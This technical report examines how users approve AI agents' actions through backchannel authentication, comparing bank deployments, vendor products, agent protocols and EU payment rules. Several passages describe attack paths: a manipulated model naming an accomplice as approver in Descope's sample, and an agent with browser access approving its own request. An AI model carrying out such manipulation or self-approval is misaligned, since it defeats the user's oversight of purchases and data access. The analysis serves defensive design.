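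The profile also builds on FAPI 1.0, but the group now recommends that new systems adopt FAPI 2.0. In the OpenID Foundation's open issue *Align FAPI-CIBA to FAPI2-baseline/advanced*, members discuss whether signed requests should remain compulsory, since the basic level of FAPI 2.0 does not require them. A bank that dropped the signature would lose its audit evidence.

### Who actually uses it

The UK's national open banking standard was early to include the flow. According to Open Banking's *Security Profiles*, it has covered decoupled flows since 2018 and still refers developers to the CIBA profile. But OBIE marked all its decoupled requirements as optional to implement. Although the standard had to make the flow possible, each bank could decide whether to build it, so the standard is poor evidence that British customers can use it.

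In New Zealand, Payments NZ's *Explaining decoupled authorisation flow* traces the country's version of the flow to the UK standard and, through that, to FAPI-CIBA. It lists as a benefit that the customer need not always be present when a third party asks for authorization. The Payments NZ API Centre (2025) set 30 May 2025 as the date for the four largest banks, ANZ, ASB, BNZ and Westpac, to implement a payment standard that includes the flow, with Kiwibank to follow by May 2026. The law has required the four largest banks to have open banking systems live since 1 December 2025, according to the business ministry's notice *Open banking regulations now in force* (MBIE, 2025).

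Two of these banks publish details of their CIBA services, and they identify the customer differently. ANZ's *Open banking information for developers* specifies the customer's verified mobile number, the kind of fixed identifier that Tonge called open to abuse. Kiwibank's *Open banking APIs for developers* requires an earlier ID token, so a third party must connect the customer's account before it can send a request. Kiwibank's choice is safer and adds no work for an agent, because the user has to connect the agent to the account at some point anyway.

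ANZ also requires third parties to send the customer's IP address and browser details with their requests. At 03:00 the travel program would have no current details to send, which suggests that ANZ designed the service for customers who are online.

In Belgium, the identity app itsme offers a CIBA service to other companies. Like FAPI-CIBA, it accepts only signed requests and supports poll and ping but not push. A client can use a payment template that shows the amount, currency and destination account, or free text of up to 7,500 characters. Its documentation still requires clients to name itsme's token endpoint as the audience when they authenticate, one of the options that the 2025 security notice about CIBA warned against.

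Australia's version is still a draft. Postnikov (2026), in *ConnectID FAPI Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication Profile 1.0 Implementers' Draft 2*, adapts FAPI-CIBA for ConnectID, a digital identity scheme. The document is dated February 2026, and its first version November 2022. It covers online card payments, with the amount and the merchant's name as structured data, and allows only polling. An earlier draft for Australian open banking, which Bragg quoted in the issue tracker, would have banned polling. Several values in the ConnectID profile are still marked "TBC", including the five-minute time limit for a card payment.

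The time limits show what kind of customer these services expect:

| Service | How the client identifies the customer | Time to answer | A request sent at 03:00 expires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANZ, payments | verified mobile number | 7 minutes | 03:07 |
| Kiwibank | earlier ID token | 5 minutes | 03:05 |
| itsme | token from itsme | 2 minutes in the sample reply | 03:02 |
| ConnectID draft, card payments | card account number | 5 minutes by default | 03:05 |

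Actual use is harder to establish. The Payments NZ API Centre counted more than 100,000 customers and 180,000 open banking payments in October 2025, but those figures include payments approved through a browser or app redirect, and the decoupled share could be small. The banks have shown that CIBA works for a customer who has just asked to pay and has a phone within reach. With limits like these, an agent that finds a fare at 03:00 would have to hold its request until the user was likely to be awake, and then get an answer within minutes.

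## What do products and agent protocols offer today?

Several companies now sell CIBA to agent developers, and some of their products have the same short time limits as the banks' services. Auth0's documentation is detailed enough for a reader to follow one approval from start to finish. *May 2025 in Auth0* (Cidre, 2025) announced the company's CIBA flow, which became one of four features in Auth0 for AI Agents, released on 19 November 2025 (Auth0, 2025). Auth0's *Changelog* (2026) lists no change to CIBA between 22 June and 4 December 2026.

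### How an Auth0 agent asks and waits

A tool is ordinary code that the model can call with arguments, such as a product and a quantity. A developer marks a tool as needing approval by wrapping it in a function called `withAsyncAuthorization()`. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, a quickstart guide, does this with a tool that buys from an online shop. Adapted to the Northwind ticket, the settings might look like this:

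```
withAsyncAuthorization({
  userID: async () => (await getUser()).sub,
  bindingMessage: async ({ airline, price }) =>
    `Buy ${airline} EUR ${price}`,
  scopes: ["openid", "flights:buy"],
  audience: "https://booking.example",
  requestedExpiry: 21600
})
```

When the model calls the tool, the wrapper sends a CIBA request to Auth0, and the tool runs only if the user approves. The model supplies the airline and the price in its call, and the developer's code puts them into the request's message. The user's identity comes from the login session, so the model cannot choose whom to ask.

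The developer also chooses how the agent waits for the user's answer. The default, `interrupt`, suspends the tool call until the user answers. The alternative, `block`, keeps a process running while it waits. Auth0 considers `block` useful only during development, because the process could crash or time out before the answer comes. But the quickstart's own code waits this way. A developer who copied it for the 03:00 purchase would have to keep one process running until 07:30.

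If the user refuses, the quickstart's code tells the model that the user has denied the request, but it may tell the model the same thing if the request expires. CIBA has separate error codes for the two cases, but Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* describes `access_denied` as covering both. An agent built from the quickstart might therefore report that a user who was asleep had turned the ticket down.

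### Five minutes by phone, three days by email

Auth0 can reach the user through its Guardian phone app, through a company's own app with the Guardian software built in, or by email. Auth0 also mentions SMS in its overview for agent developers but does not list it as an available channel. When the package launched, only phone notifications worked. Auth0 promised email and SMS soon, and has since added email.

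According to Auth0's *Configure Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*, if both phone and email are switched on, the lifetime the client requests determines the channel. A request with a lifetime of 300 seconds or less goes to the phone, and one with a lifetime of 301 to 259,200 seconds (72 hours) goes by email. The default is 300 seconds.

A phone notification sent at 03:00 to a sleeping user would expire at 03:05, as it would at Kiwibank. The travel program needs a six-hour window, so it sends its request by email, which Auth0 considers less secure.

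A user who has not enrolled a phone gets an email instead, if the company has configured email approval. Auth0 rejects an email request if the user has no verified address.

### What the user sees

The phone fetches details from Auth0's server, including the binding message, the scopes, the service that the token is for, and any authorization details. The message is required and can have up to 64 characters, with only a few punctuation marks allowed. "Buy Northwind Air EUR 412.00" fits, but leaves little room for the route, date, passenger and baggage allowance.

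Authorization details can hold all of these. In an Auth0 example, they describe a transfer of 2,500 dollars, with both account numbers, the recipient's name and a subject line, and the Guardian app displays them on its approval screen. A company with its own app has to build that screen itself. The Guardian software includes a function that returns only the details of one chosen type, but Auth0 warns developers to show all the relevant details whatever their type, because an app that showed only payment details could hide a second permission in the same request.

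Auth0's email shows the binding message as a "request code" next to the link. In the browser, the user logs in if necessary, then approves or refuses the request. Auth0's *Email Notifications with CIBA* says that the company must customise this consent page and can ask for a second login factor. Auth0 sends each user at most five requests a minute.

How much the user learns depends on the developer. The quickstart sends no authorization details, and its message contains only a product and a quantity, such as "Do you want to buy 1 XYZ phone". The JavaScript version of the tool also accepts a price limit, but the message doesn't include it, so the user could approve the purchase without knowing how much the agent might spend. This sample doesn't support Auth0's statement in the same guide that the user "knows exactly what they're authorizing", though a developer could fix it by adding the price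 limit to the message.

### What comes back

After the user approves, the client's next polling call returns an access token, an ID token and a copy of any authorization details. The tool attaches the access token to its order. In the quickstart's JavaScript code, the model receives only the shop's status text, not the token. The client gets a refresh token only if it requested `offline_access`, which Auth0 says has no meaning for a one-time approval.

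The token does not by itself restrict the agent to the approved purchase. Auth0 checks only that each entry in the authorization details has a permitted type, and leaves it to the service that receives the token to check the contents. If the booking service doesn't compare those contents with the order, the approved price has no effect. The token may also last a long time; the sample in Auth0's email guide is valid for 86,400 seconds, or one day.

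### Who can use it, and for how much

Auth0 allows CIBA only for confidential clients that are first-party, meaning they belong to the company whose Auth0 account they use. So the travel company could use CIBA to protect its own booking service. But if Northwind used Auth0, an independent travel agent could not send approval requests through Northwind's account.

Auth0 is adding other methods for outside agents. In November 2026 it released beta support for the Personal Agent Protocol, in which users sign in on a company's own login page and give one particular agent limited, revocable access. The announcement does not mention approval of individual actions. Another feature, released to some customers in July 2026, lets a background agent collect a user's stored credentials for services such as Gmail when nobody is signed in. Auth0's example is an agent that runs at 2 a.m., which is close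 to the Northwind case, except that this agent relies on standing permission instead of asking the user.

Auth0's free plan does not include CIBA. Customers on the Essentials and Professional plans can buy it in an add-on that costs half the base price, according to Auth0's price list. The cheapest plan with the add-on costs $53 a month, for a consumer application with up to 500 active users. The Enterprise plan includes phone notifications, but email notifications need the add-on there too, according to Auth0's *Secure Your AI Agents*. The table in that post marks asynchronous authorization as not available in three of the four plans, although the post's subtitle is "The Power is Already in Your Auth0 Plan".

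According to the price list, `private_key_jwt` is also available only to Enterprise customers. A small company would therefore probably have to authenticate its agent with a shared secret, although Fernandez and colleagues recommend public-key methods.

### Descope, Ping Identity and MuleSoft

Descope, another login company, shows how to add CIBA to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its tutorial *CIBA for AI Agents With Claude Code Hooks*. When a file-reading tool is first called, it returns a signal that it needs approval. A hook, a script that Claude Code runs after a tool call, detects the signal, sends the CIBA request and polls for the answer. If the user approves, the hook repeats the original call with the token. The model receives the file's contents but not the token, much as in Auth0's quickstart.

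Descope promises an explicit prompt for the exact action, but the prompt in the sample code reads "Claude agent is requesting access: files.read" and doesn't name the file. The token would allow access to any file the server can read. The only limit is that the hook uses the token once, for the original call.

A worse problem is that the model supplies the email address of the person to ask. The server checks that the token is valid and has the right scope, but it doesn't check whose approval it represents. If an attacker manipulated the model into naming an accomplice with an account, the accomplice's approval would unlock the user's file. Taking the address from the user's login would prevent this. (The hook also adds only two seconds after a `slow_down` error, where CIBA requires at least five.)

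PingOne, Ping Identity's cloud service, leaves much less room for describing an action than the company's other servers. Its binding message can have at most eight characters, which is enough for a matching code but not for a description. According to Ping Identity, a request lasts 120 seconds by default and 300 at most.

The customer designs the approval steps in DaVinci, Ping Identity's tool for building login flows. The client selects a flow through `acr_values`, CIBA's field for preferred kinds of authentication. Ping Identity's *March 2026* (2026) release notes list two new DaVinci building blocks that return a success or an error at the end of a CIBA flow.

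MuleSoft's *OAuth 2.0 OBO Credential Injection Policy* describes how a gateway between agents and the services they call can obtain the user's approval. When an agent makes a call that the policy covers, the gateway sends a CIBA request to the company's identity provider and returns status 401 to the agent, with an instruction to retry in five seconds. Once the user has approved, the gateway attaches the new token and forwards the call. The gateway uses the token that came with the agent's call to identify whom to ask, which is much safer than letting the model choose.

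The gateway then stores the approved token and reuses it when later calls arrive with the same incoming token. This saves the user from repeated requests, but until the token expires, approving one ticket could also let a second order through. Customers who run several copies of the gateway have to share the token store between them. MuleSoft warns that otherwise the copies may start duplicate CIBA requests, and the user could get two prompts for one purchase.

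MuleSoft claims in its product announcement that the feature needs no changes to the software on either side of the gateway, but an agent that treats a 401 as a final failure would have to be changed to retry. MuleSoft also promises that every interaction will be attributable to a specific, verified user intent. The stored token undermines this, since a user who approved the first call may not know about the second. The company extended the policy to a second gateway product in April 2026, according to its *OAuth 2.0 OBO Credential Injection* (2026) release notes.

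| | Delivery | Channels | What the message can carry | Longest lifetime | Is the token limited to the approved action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | poll | Guardian app, custom app, email | 64 characters, plus authorization details | 5 minutes by phone, 72 hours by email | only if the service checks the details |
| Descope | poll | email | free text; the scope in the sample | adjustable, 3 minutes by default | no, any file within the scope |
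| Ping Identity (PingOne) | poll | depends on the DaVinci flow | 8 characters | 5 minutes | no field for it beyond the scope |
| MuleSoft | the gateway polls, the agent retries | depends on the identity provider | optional text set in the policy | depends on the identity provider | no, the gateway reuses it |

None of these four products limits the token to the approved purchase without extra work by the developer. Auth0 comes closest because it passes the approved details on to the service. It is also the only one whose documented time limit clearly covers the six hours needed for the Northwind ticket.

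### Other suppliers

Suppliers choose to make phone notifications expire quickly; CIBA does not require it. Signicat, a European identity company, lets users approve requests in a phone app with a PIN. In its *CIBA flow with MobileID*, the default session lasts 52 hours (187,200 seconds). In principle, a request sent at 03:00 could wait in the app until the user woke up, without falling back on email.

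Approval requests in Transmit Security's service expire after ten minutes by default. In the sample request, the service emails the user an approval link, introduced by a sentence that the client supplies. The client could use that sentence to describe the purchase or to mislead the user about it.

WSO2 can send the approval link by email or SMS, or return it to the client, which then has to deliver it to the user. Returning it to the client would let a travel program show the link in its chat window. But it also gives the agent the address of the approval page, which makes it easier for an agent with access to the user's browser to approve its own request.

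Truora's Consent Gate goes furthest beyond a yes or no. The client can compose a longer prompt from blocks of content and add a short form, so a user could approve the flight and choose a seat in the same step. Consent Gate sends the result to an address that the client provides, so the client doesn't have to poll for it.

Developers comparing suppliers may need to check the standards they cite. WorkOS's guide calls CIBA "RFC 9126", but that document defines Pushed Authorization Requests, in which a client sends the details of a login request directly to the server before redirecting the user's browser. CIBA has no RFC number because the OpenID Foundation published it, not the IETF. The mistake could waste a developer's time, since a pushed authorization request still needs the user's browser and would fail when the user is absent, as an ordinary redirect would.

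### What is known about real use

These documents show what the products can do, but they contain no figures on how many agents send such requests or how often users approve them. Auth0's launch announcement gives the example of a purchase that needs confirmation but names no customer that uses the feature. Auth0 states a limit of 500 new requests a minute for each customer account, but this doesn't show how many requests customers send.

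According to Descope, widely used agent applications such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and ChatGPT do not support CIBA natively. To use it, a developer needs to be able to change the agent's code or attach a script like Descope's hook. CIBA is therefore probably used now mostly in agents that companies build for their own customers and staff.

### How agent protocols connect to an approval

In the Model Context Protocol, the agent application is the client, and a server provides each set of tools. CIBA is not among the protocol's official authorization extensions, although a working group is discussing it, according to Descope. The protocol does let a server send the user a question during a tool call, through a feature called elicitation.

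Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the client displays a short form and passes the answers back to the server, so the client can read them. The November 2025 version of the protocol added URL mode, which moves the question to a web page outside the client. For the Northwind ticket, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the airline's "buy" tool.
2. The airline's server replies with a web address and a sentence explaining why the user should visit it.
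3. The client shows both to the user and asks whether to open the page.
4. The user opens the page in a browser, logs in to the airline and approves the purchase there.
5. The server can notify the client that the user has finished, and the client can try the tool again.

If the user agrees in step 3, the client reports "accept" to the server. This means only that the user was willing to open the page, so a server that treated it as approval of the purchase would sell the ticket too early. The server also has to check that the person who logs in is the user it created the address for. Otherwise an attacker could start a purchase and send the link to somebody else.

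URL mode doesn't reach an absent user, but it could work with CIBA. The airline's server would send a CIBA request to the user's phone and tell the agent to retry later. MuleSoft's gateway already does something similar for ordinary web calls. However, developers would have to agree on how a tool signals that it is waiting, because Descope invented the signal used in its tutorial.

Kasselman and colleagues address human confirmation more directly in an IETF draft on authentication and authorization for AI agents. If an authorization server decides that a request needs the user's explicit confirmation, the agent can use CIBA to obtain it. The draft also covers agents that ask in their own interface, as many do before they run a tool. A click there is not enough, and the agent must turn it into an authorization from the server. The draft may still be changed or abandoned, so it shows what some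 specialists want agents to do but does not yet bind any supplier.

South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation also favours existing standards over new, proprietary ones, and presents CIBA as a way to get approval for an agent that works in the background. It recommends that agents have their own identities and act under explicit delegation, so that a service can tell the agent from the user it acts for. It also recommends that companies manage those identities from creation to removal, much as they manage staff accounts. For the Northwind ticket, this would let the airline record that the travel agent placed the order and that the user had authorized it to act. The record would still need to include the approved price and flight to show that the user had agreed to this ticket.

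## How did payment law tie an approval to one payment?

Banks faced a similar problem with online transfers. A customer's code could prove who was paying but not what they had agreed to pay. EU law now requires "dynamic linking", which means the code that approves a remote payment must be specific to the amount and payee shown to the payer. This rule is in Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which supplements PSD2.

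### How malware used a valid code

Many banks used to confirm online transfers with a one-time code from a printed list or a small electronic token. The code had no connection to the transfer it confirmed, and criminals took advantage of this with malware inside the customer's browser:

1. The customer fills in a transfer of EUR 412.00 to Northwind Air and enters a valid code.
2. Before the browser encrypts and sends the order, the malware changes the amount to EUR 4,120.00 and the account to an accomplice's.
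3. The bank receives the altered order with a valid code and pays the accomplice.
4. The malware continues to show a payment of EUR 412.00 to Northwind Air on the customer's screen.

Encrypting the connection does not stop the bank from paying the wrong person, because the malware changes the order before it is encrypted. A stronger password doesn't either, because the real customer is the one logging in. The regulation requires payment providers to watch for signs of malware in any session where a customer authenticates.

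### "What you see is what you sign"

People working on digital signatures had already described the underlying problem. A signature proves that someone's key signed certain data, but it doesn't prove that the person saw that data. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder Peter Landrock and its chief technology officer Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" as the title of a 1998 article. *See what you sign secure implementations of digital signatures* (Weber, 1998) used nearly the same words, so specialists probably already knew the idea.

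The principle requires that a signature cover exactly what the signer is shown. *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system built on this principle, in which people can sign only the document they can see. The system also manages their keys so that a fraudster cannot trick them into giving one away.

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the signed bits, only one possible representation of them. For example, a German reader would take "1.234" to mean more than a thousand and a British reader would take it to mean slightly more than one, although the signed bits are the same. A long contract with fonts, tables and embedded files offers many more chances for such differences. A payment approval is much easier to get right because it needs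 to show only an amount and a payee, in a format the bank can fix in advance.

In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh identify a second weakness in the device on which the person signs. If malware or a fault affects that device, a strong signature algorithm doesn't help, and the law may hold someone to a document they never agreed to or let them escape one they did agree to. Attackers have a strong financial reason to tamper with such devices.

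### What Article 5 requires

Article 5 applies when a bank or other payment provider has to use strong customer authentication for a remote electronic payment. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three elements: something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). These elements produce an authentication code. The European Commission does not prescribe the code's form, but the provider may accept each code only once, and it must be impossible to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one.

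For the payment itself, the provider must meet four requirements:

- **Awareness.** It makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- **A specific code.** It generates a code that is specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- **A matching payment.** It accepts a code only if the code corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- **Invalidation.** Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

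An approval needs both a display of the payment details and a code specific to them, because malware could still change the order after the details are displayed, and a customer who never saw the details would not know what the code covered.

The provider must also protect the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount, the payee and the information displayed to the payer, from the generation of the code until its use. Otherwise malware could display EUR 412.00 while the device computed a code for EUR 4,120.00, and the code would match the fraudulent payment.

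The regulation doesn't require a separate device for approval. If the customer uses a phone or other device that also runs unrelated software, the provider must take measures to limit the damage if that device is compromised. These must include separate secure environments for the software, checks that nobody has altered the software or the device, and ways to limit the consequences if someone has.

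All these duties fall on payment providers. If the travel company's login service asks the user to approve the Northwind ticket through CIBA, that approval does not by itself satisfy the user's bank. The bank may send its own request when the agent tries to pay, and the user would then have to approve the same purchase twice.

### A keyed code for the Northwind ticket

One way to build such a code is to compute it from the payment details with a secret key. Suppose that the bank and the user's approval device share a key K. The bank also chooses a nonce, a value it uses only once, and sends it to the device with the amount and the payee. The device shows the details, and if the user approves, it computes:

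```
code = shorten( HMAC(K, "412.00 EUR, Northwind Air, 83b1f0") )
     = 302914
```

HMAC is a standard function that computes a result from a secret key and a message. Changing one character of the message gives an unrelated result, which nobody can predict without the key. The last step shortens the result to six digits so that a person can type it.

When the code comes back, the bank doesn't just check whether it has seen the number before. It repeats the calculation with the details of the payment it is about to make and compares the results. The codes here are invented:

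| Payment the bank is about to make | Code it computes | Code it received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412.00 EUR, Northwind Air, 83b1f0 | 302914 | 302914 | pays |
| 4,120.00 EUR, Northwind Air, 83b1f0 | 771058 | 302914 | refuses |
| 412.00 EUR, Northwind Tours, 83b1f0 | 046623 | 302914 | refuses |
| 412.00 EUR, Northwind Air, c2097e | 518340 | 302914 | refuses |

In the second row, malware has changed the amount after the user approved it. In the last row, someone tries to reuse the code for another ticket at the same price, but the code fails because the nonce is different.

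Malware could instead change the amount before the bank sends the details to the approval device. The device would then show EUR 4,120.00 and compute a valid code for it, so the user would have to notice the wrong amount. Malware that skipped the user and guessed a six-digit code would have a one in a million chance each time. The regulation requires the provider to block further attempts after at most five failures in a row, so the total chance is about one in 200,000.

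If the user later disputes the purchase, the code alone can't prove to a court that the user approved it, because the bank also has the shared key and could have computed the code itself. A digital signature avoids this problem, because the device signs with a private key that the bank doesn't have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in aiAuthZ, an earlier gateway by Kodathala that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy and uses a shared key for its receipts.

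Someone asked the European Banking Authority whether it would be enough to include a meaningful part of the payee's identifier in the calculation (*Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, 2019). When a device receives the details electronically, there is little reason to leave anything out, because HMAC accepts input of any length. Using part of the identifier mainly helps customers who have to type it into a card reader, but an attacker might then look for another account with the same digits in that part.

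### Batches and exemptions

When a payer approves several payments at once, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, which is a weaker link than for a single payment. Suppose the payer approves EUR 412.00 for Northwind and EUR 300.00 for a hotel, a total of EUR 712.00. If malware changed the payments to EUR 112.00 and EUR 600.00, the total and the payees would stay the same, so a code that covered only those would still match. A bank can prevent this by including each amount in the code's calculation.

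In the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, someone asks whether the batch rule requires the payer to be made aware of every payee. By the standard of "what you see is what you sign", the payer should be, because a code could otherwise cover a payee the payer never saw.

A separate rule covers card payments that block funds in advance, such as a deposit. If the payer has agreed to the exact amount to be blocked, the code must be specific to that amount.

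Many payments don't need strong authentication at all, and in those cases no code links the approval to the payment. The main exemptions for remote payments are:

- payments of up to EUR 30, as long as earlier ones since the last strong authentication total no more than EUR 100 or number no more than five
- payments to someone on a list of trusted payees that the customer has set up with strong authentication
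- later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, after the customer has authenticated the first
- payments that the provider's real-time analysis rates as low risk, up to a limit that depends on the provider's fraud rate

The regulation also exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same provider, and payments through some business systems that consumers cannot use. For payments in person, it exempts payments at transport and parking machines, and contactless purchases of up to EUR 50 within similar running limits.

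At EUR 412.00, the Northwind ticket is too expensive for the low-value exemption. The bank could skip the check if the user had listed Northwind as a trusted payee, but then it could also skip it for an order of EUR 4,120.00. The low-risk exemption might not apply to an agent's purchase. The bank has to look for unusual spending, device information and locations, and an order from a data centre at 03:00 could well trigger a warning.

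### What the rule stops, and what it does not

Dynamic linking stops an attacker from changing the amount or payee after approval, if the bank checks the code properly. It also makes a stolen code much less useful. If a fake website collects the code for the Northwind ticket, the fraudster cannot use it to pay himself. He would have to start his own payment and persuade the user to approve it, and the approval screen would show his account as the payee.

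The rule does little to protect a payer deceived about who the payee is. A forged invoice might give Northwind's name with a fraudster's account number, or a caller claiming to be from the bank might persuade a customer to move money to a "safe account". In both cases, the customer sees the amount and the payee, approves them, and produces a valid code. Showing the details also doesn't help a customer who doesn't read them.

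Checking the payee's name against the account number can expose the forged invoice. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), providers in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since 9 October 2025. The check does not help if the fraudster has opened an account in the name shown on the invoice.

The rule protects the amount and payee, but these also leave out much of what matters to the user, such as which flight the payment buys. If the agent books the wrong day or misspells the passenger's name, the user can still approve EUR 412.00 to Northwind Air and the code will match. If the travel company collects the money and pays the airline later, the screen may show the travel company as the payee instead of the airline.

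### The replacement regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU adopted its position on both texts on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the regulation by 45 votes to 2. The full Parliament has tentatively scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026. Rejecting or changing the text at this stage would take an absolute majority of its members.

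The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April keeps dynamic linking, so remote payment orders still need authentication linked to a specific amount and payee. For payments where the customer holds a phone near a terminal and needs an internet connection to authenticate, the provider may use other standardised measures with an identical effect. The text leaves the detailed requirements and the exemptions to technical standards, which the EBA has to draft within a year after the regulation enters into force. The successor to Article 5 therefore does not exist yet.

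The new regulation also addresses some of the deception that dynamic linking cannot stop. It extends the name check to all credit transfers. If a fraudster impersonates the customer's payment provider, the provider must refund the full amount, as long as the customer promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police. A customer who was grossly negligent loses this right, but the provider must prove the negligence. According to The Paypers, the refund does not cover investment scams, romance scams or people posing as police officers.

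The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will start between November 2028 and January 2029, and the wider name check will follow about six months later.

### What protects the screen

Dynamic linking depends on a screen that malware cannot alter. A card reader with its own screen is a simple way to provide one. The customer inserts a bank card, and the reader receives the payment details, for example by scanning a pattern on the computer screen. The reader displays the details, and the chip on the card computes the code. Because the reader runs hardly any other software, malware on the computer has little chance of changing what the reader displays.

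Card readers that rely on typed numbers are easier to abuse. Malware could ask the customer to enter an accomplice's account number as a "security check", and if the reader doesn't label the number properly, its display won't expose the trick. Card readers also don't suit an absent user, who has to find the reader and the card before approving anything. Some banks still issue them, and the April text of the new regulation gives banks a reason to keep such an option, because they may not make authentication depend on owning a smartphone unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service.

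Banking apps are now a common way to approve payments. They are far more convenient because the phone can receive a notification anywhere, and they can show the amount and payee in full. But the phone's operating system controls the screen, so malware with enough control over the phone could change what the customer sees. Starting the payment on a laptop and approving it on the phone still gives some protection, since an attacker would have to compromise both devices, but a customer who does both on the phone loses that protection.

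#### Android Protected Confirmation

Google (2018) launched Android Protected Confirmation to give phones a screen that would remain trustworthy even if malware controlled the rest of the device. It was an optional feature of Android 9, available first on the Pixel 3 and Pixel 3 XL. Google proposed using it for payments and for medical tasks such as controlling an insulin pump from a phone.

The feature draws its prompt from a separate, hardware-protected part of the phone. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the result is reliable even if an attacker has compromised the kernel, the core of the operating system. The rules in *Protected confirmation implementation* forbid other notifications from covering the prompt. They also require the phone to ignore touches for at least one second, so the user has time to react to an unexpected prompt. The prompt does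 not support screen rotation, because an attacker could use it to misplace buttons.

Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* explains how a bank could use it:

1. The app creates a key that works only with confirmed prompts, and the bank checks a certificate proving this.
2. For each payment, the bank sends the app a nonce.
3. The phone shows a text such as "Pay EUR 412.00 to Northwind Air".
4. If the user approves, the app uses the key to sign a record containing the text and the nonce.
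5. The bank checks the signature, the nonce and the text before it pays.

The bank must check the text because that is the only part the user approved. Otherwise, a compromised app could show a payment of EUR 412.00 and then send an order for EUR 4,120.00 with a genuine signature. The prompt may also be unavailable to users who are running accessibility services.

The feature spread little beyond Google's own Pixel phones. Google (2023) still reported interest across the industry and hoped to form an alliance around the feature, but Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that by January 2024 the company was considering retiring it.

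A change to Android's source code, preserved in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, gives the reasons for the deprecation. Each phone maker had to write and maintain a lot of code for its own hardware, and few app developers used the result. The change recommends keys that a user unlocks by authenticating, which it describes as less secure but more widely available. These keys show that the user authenticated, but they don't protect the text on the screen.

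A later change, Bires's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, reversed what it described as an "inadvertent partial" deprecation, but this does not establish whether Google has dropped its plan to retire the feature. The developer page, last updated on 13 February 2026, carries no deprecation notice. Either way, a bank could not rely on the feature for all its customers, because many phones lack the special hardware it needs.

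#### Web standards

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, once included two optional extensions for confirming transactions. A website could use `txAuthSimple` to send a short text for the user to confirm, or `txAuthGeneric` to send other content, such as an image. The user's authenticator, such as a phone or a security key, would then include the confirmed content in what it signed.

Level 2 of the standard omitted the extensions because browsers did not support them. Lundberg (2021) explained that representatives of the major browsers had no plans to add support, and that support in security keys alone was not enough. Bradley (2023) added that W3C, which publishes web standards, requires a minimum number of browsers to implement a feature, so keeping the extensions would have delayed Level 2.

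Rusnak (2021) called the removal "a great shame" because security keys with their own screens already existed and could have displayed the details. The working group did not deprecate the extensions, and Waite (2021) noted that their Level 1 definitions remain valid, but they are little use to a bank whose customers' browsers ignore them. A proposal to bring back a similar extension was under discussion in 2024, and Lindemann (2024) suggested reusing the name `txAuthSimple`.

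An ordinary passkey can still sign a specific payment if the bank puts a hash of the payment details into the challenge, the value that the passkey signs. However, Kodathala and colleagues point out that the authenticator doesn't display the challenge, so the user sees only what the web page shows. A compromised page could show one payment and have the user sign another.

Secure Payment Confirmation has the browser, rather than the merchant's page, display the payment. cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation* lists explicit fields for the payment method, currency, amount and payee, which plain WebAuthn lacks. Separating payments from logins also makes it harder for an attacker to pass off a login signature as a payment approval. W3C's *Call for Implementations* presents the resulting evidence of consent as a way to help meet rules such as PSD2. The page can't alter the browser's dialog, but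 malware that controls the browser or the computer might.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) is still a Candidate Recommendation Draft, dated 2 July, one stage short of a finished standard. Keys tied to a particular device have fully launched on macOS and Windows, according to an update in Jacobs (2026), but browser support remains narrow. A newer function for checking which features are available is expected to work only in Chromium-based browsers for the foreseeable future, according to the *Intent to Prototype* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. A further limitation for the Northwind ticket is that the dialog appears during a web checkout and the user is asleep.

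The screens with the strongest protection are therefore also hard to use widely:

| Method | What protects the displayed details | Status in December 2026 | Reason for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reader with a screen | a separate device with little other software | some banks still issue them | not withdrawn |
| Banking app | the phone's operating system and the app's own checks | in common use | not withdrawn |
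| Android Protected Confirmation | a hardware-protected part of the phone | documented, but future unclear | cost to phone makers and few developers, according to the reversed deprecation |
| WebAuthn transaction extensions | the authenticator or browser | absent from Level 2; Level 1 definitions still valid | no support from major browsers |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | a dialog controlled by the browser | draft standard, mainly in Chromium browsers | not withdrawn |

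## How can an approval be tied to one exact agent action?

Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee, and many agent actions involve no payment at all. Developers can connect an approval to the whole Northwind purchase with anything from a short code to a signature over a digest (another name for a hash) of the complete action:

| | Who supplies the content | What the user's approval covers | What Northwind can enforce |
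|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code, "NW-7K2P" | the client | a request with this code | the token's scope |
| Free text, "Buy Northwind Air EUR 412.00" | the client, perhaps with values from the model | the text | the token's scope |
| Authorization details | the client, in a format the authorization server accepts | the listed fields | those fields, if it compares them with the order |
| Signed digest | a trusted gateway, from the agent's actual call | every argument of the call | the exact call, once, if all orders have to come through the gateway |

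### A matching code needs two screens

Fernandez and colleagues intended the binding message to help a user compare two screens. It doesn't have to describe the purchase, because a shopper can read the goods and the price on the payment terminal. The user who wakes at 07:30 has only the phone and can't check those details on a second screen.

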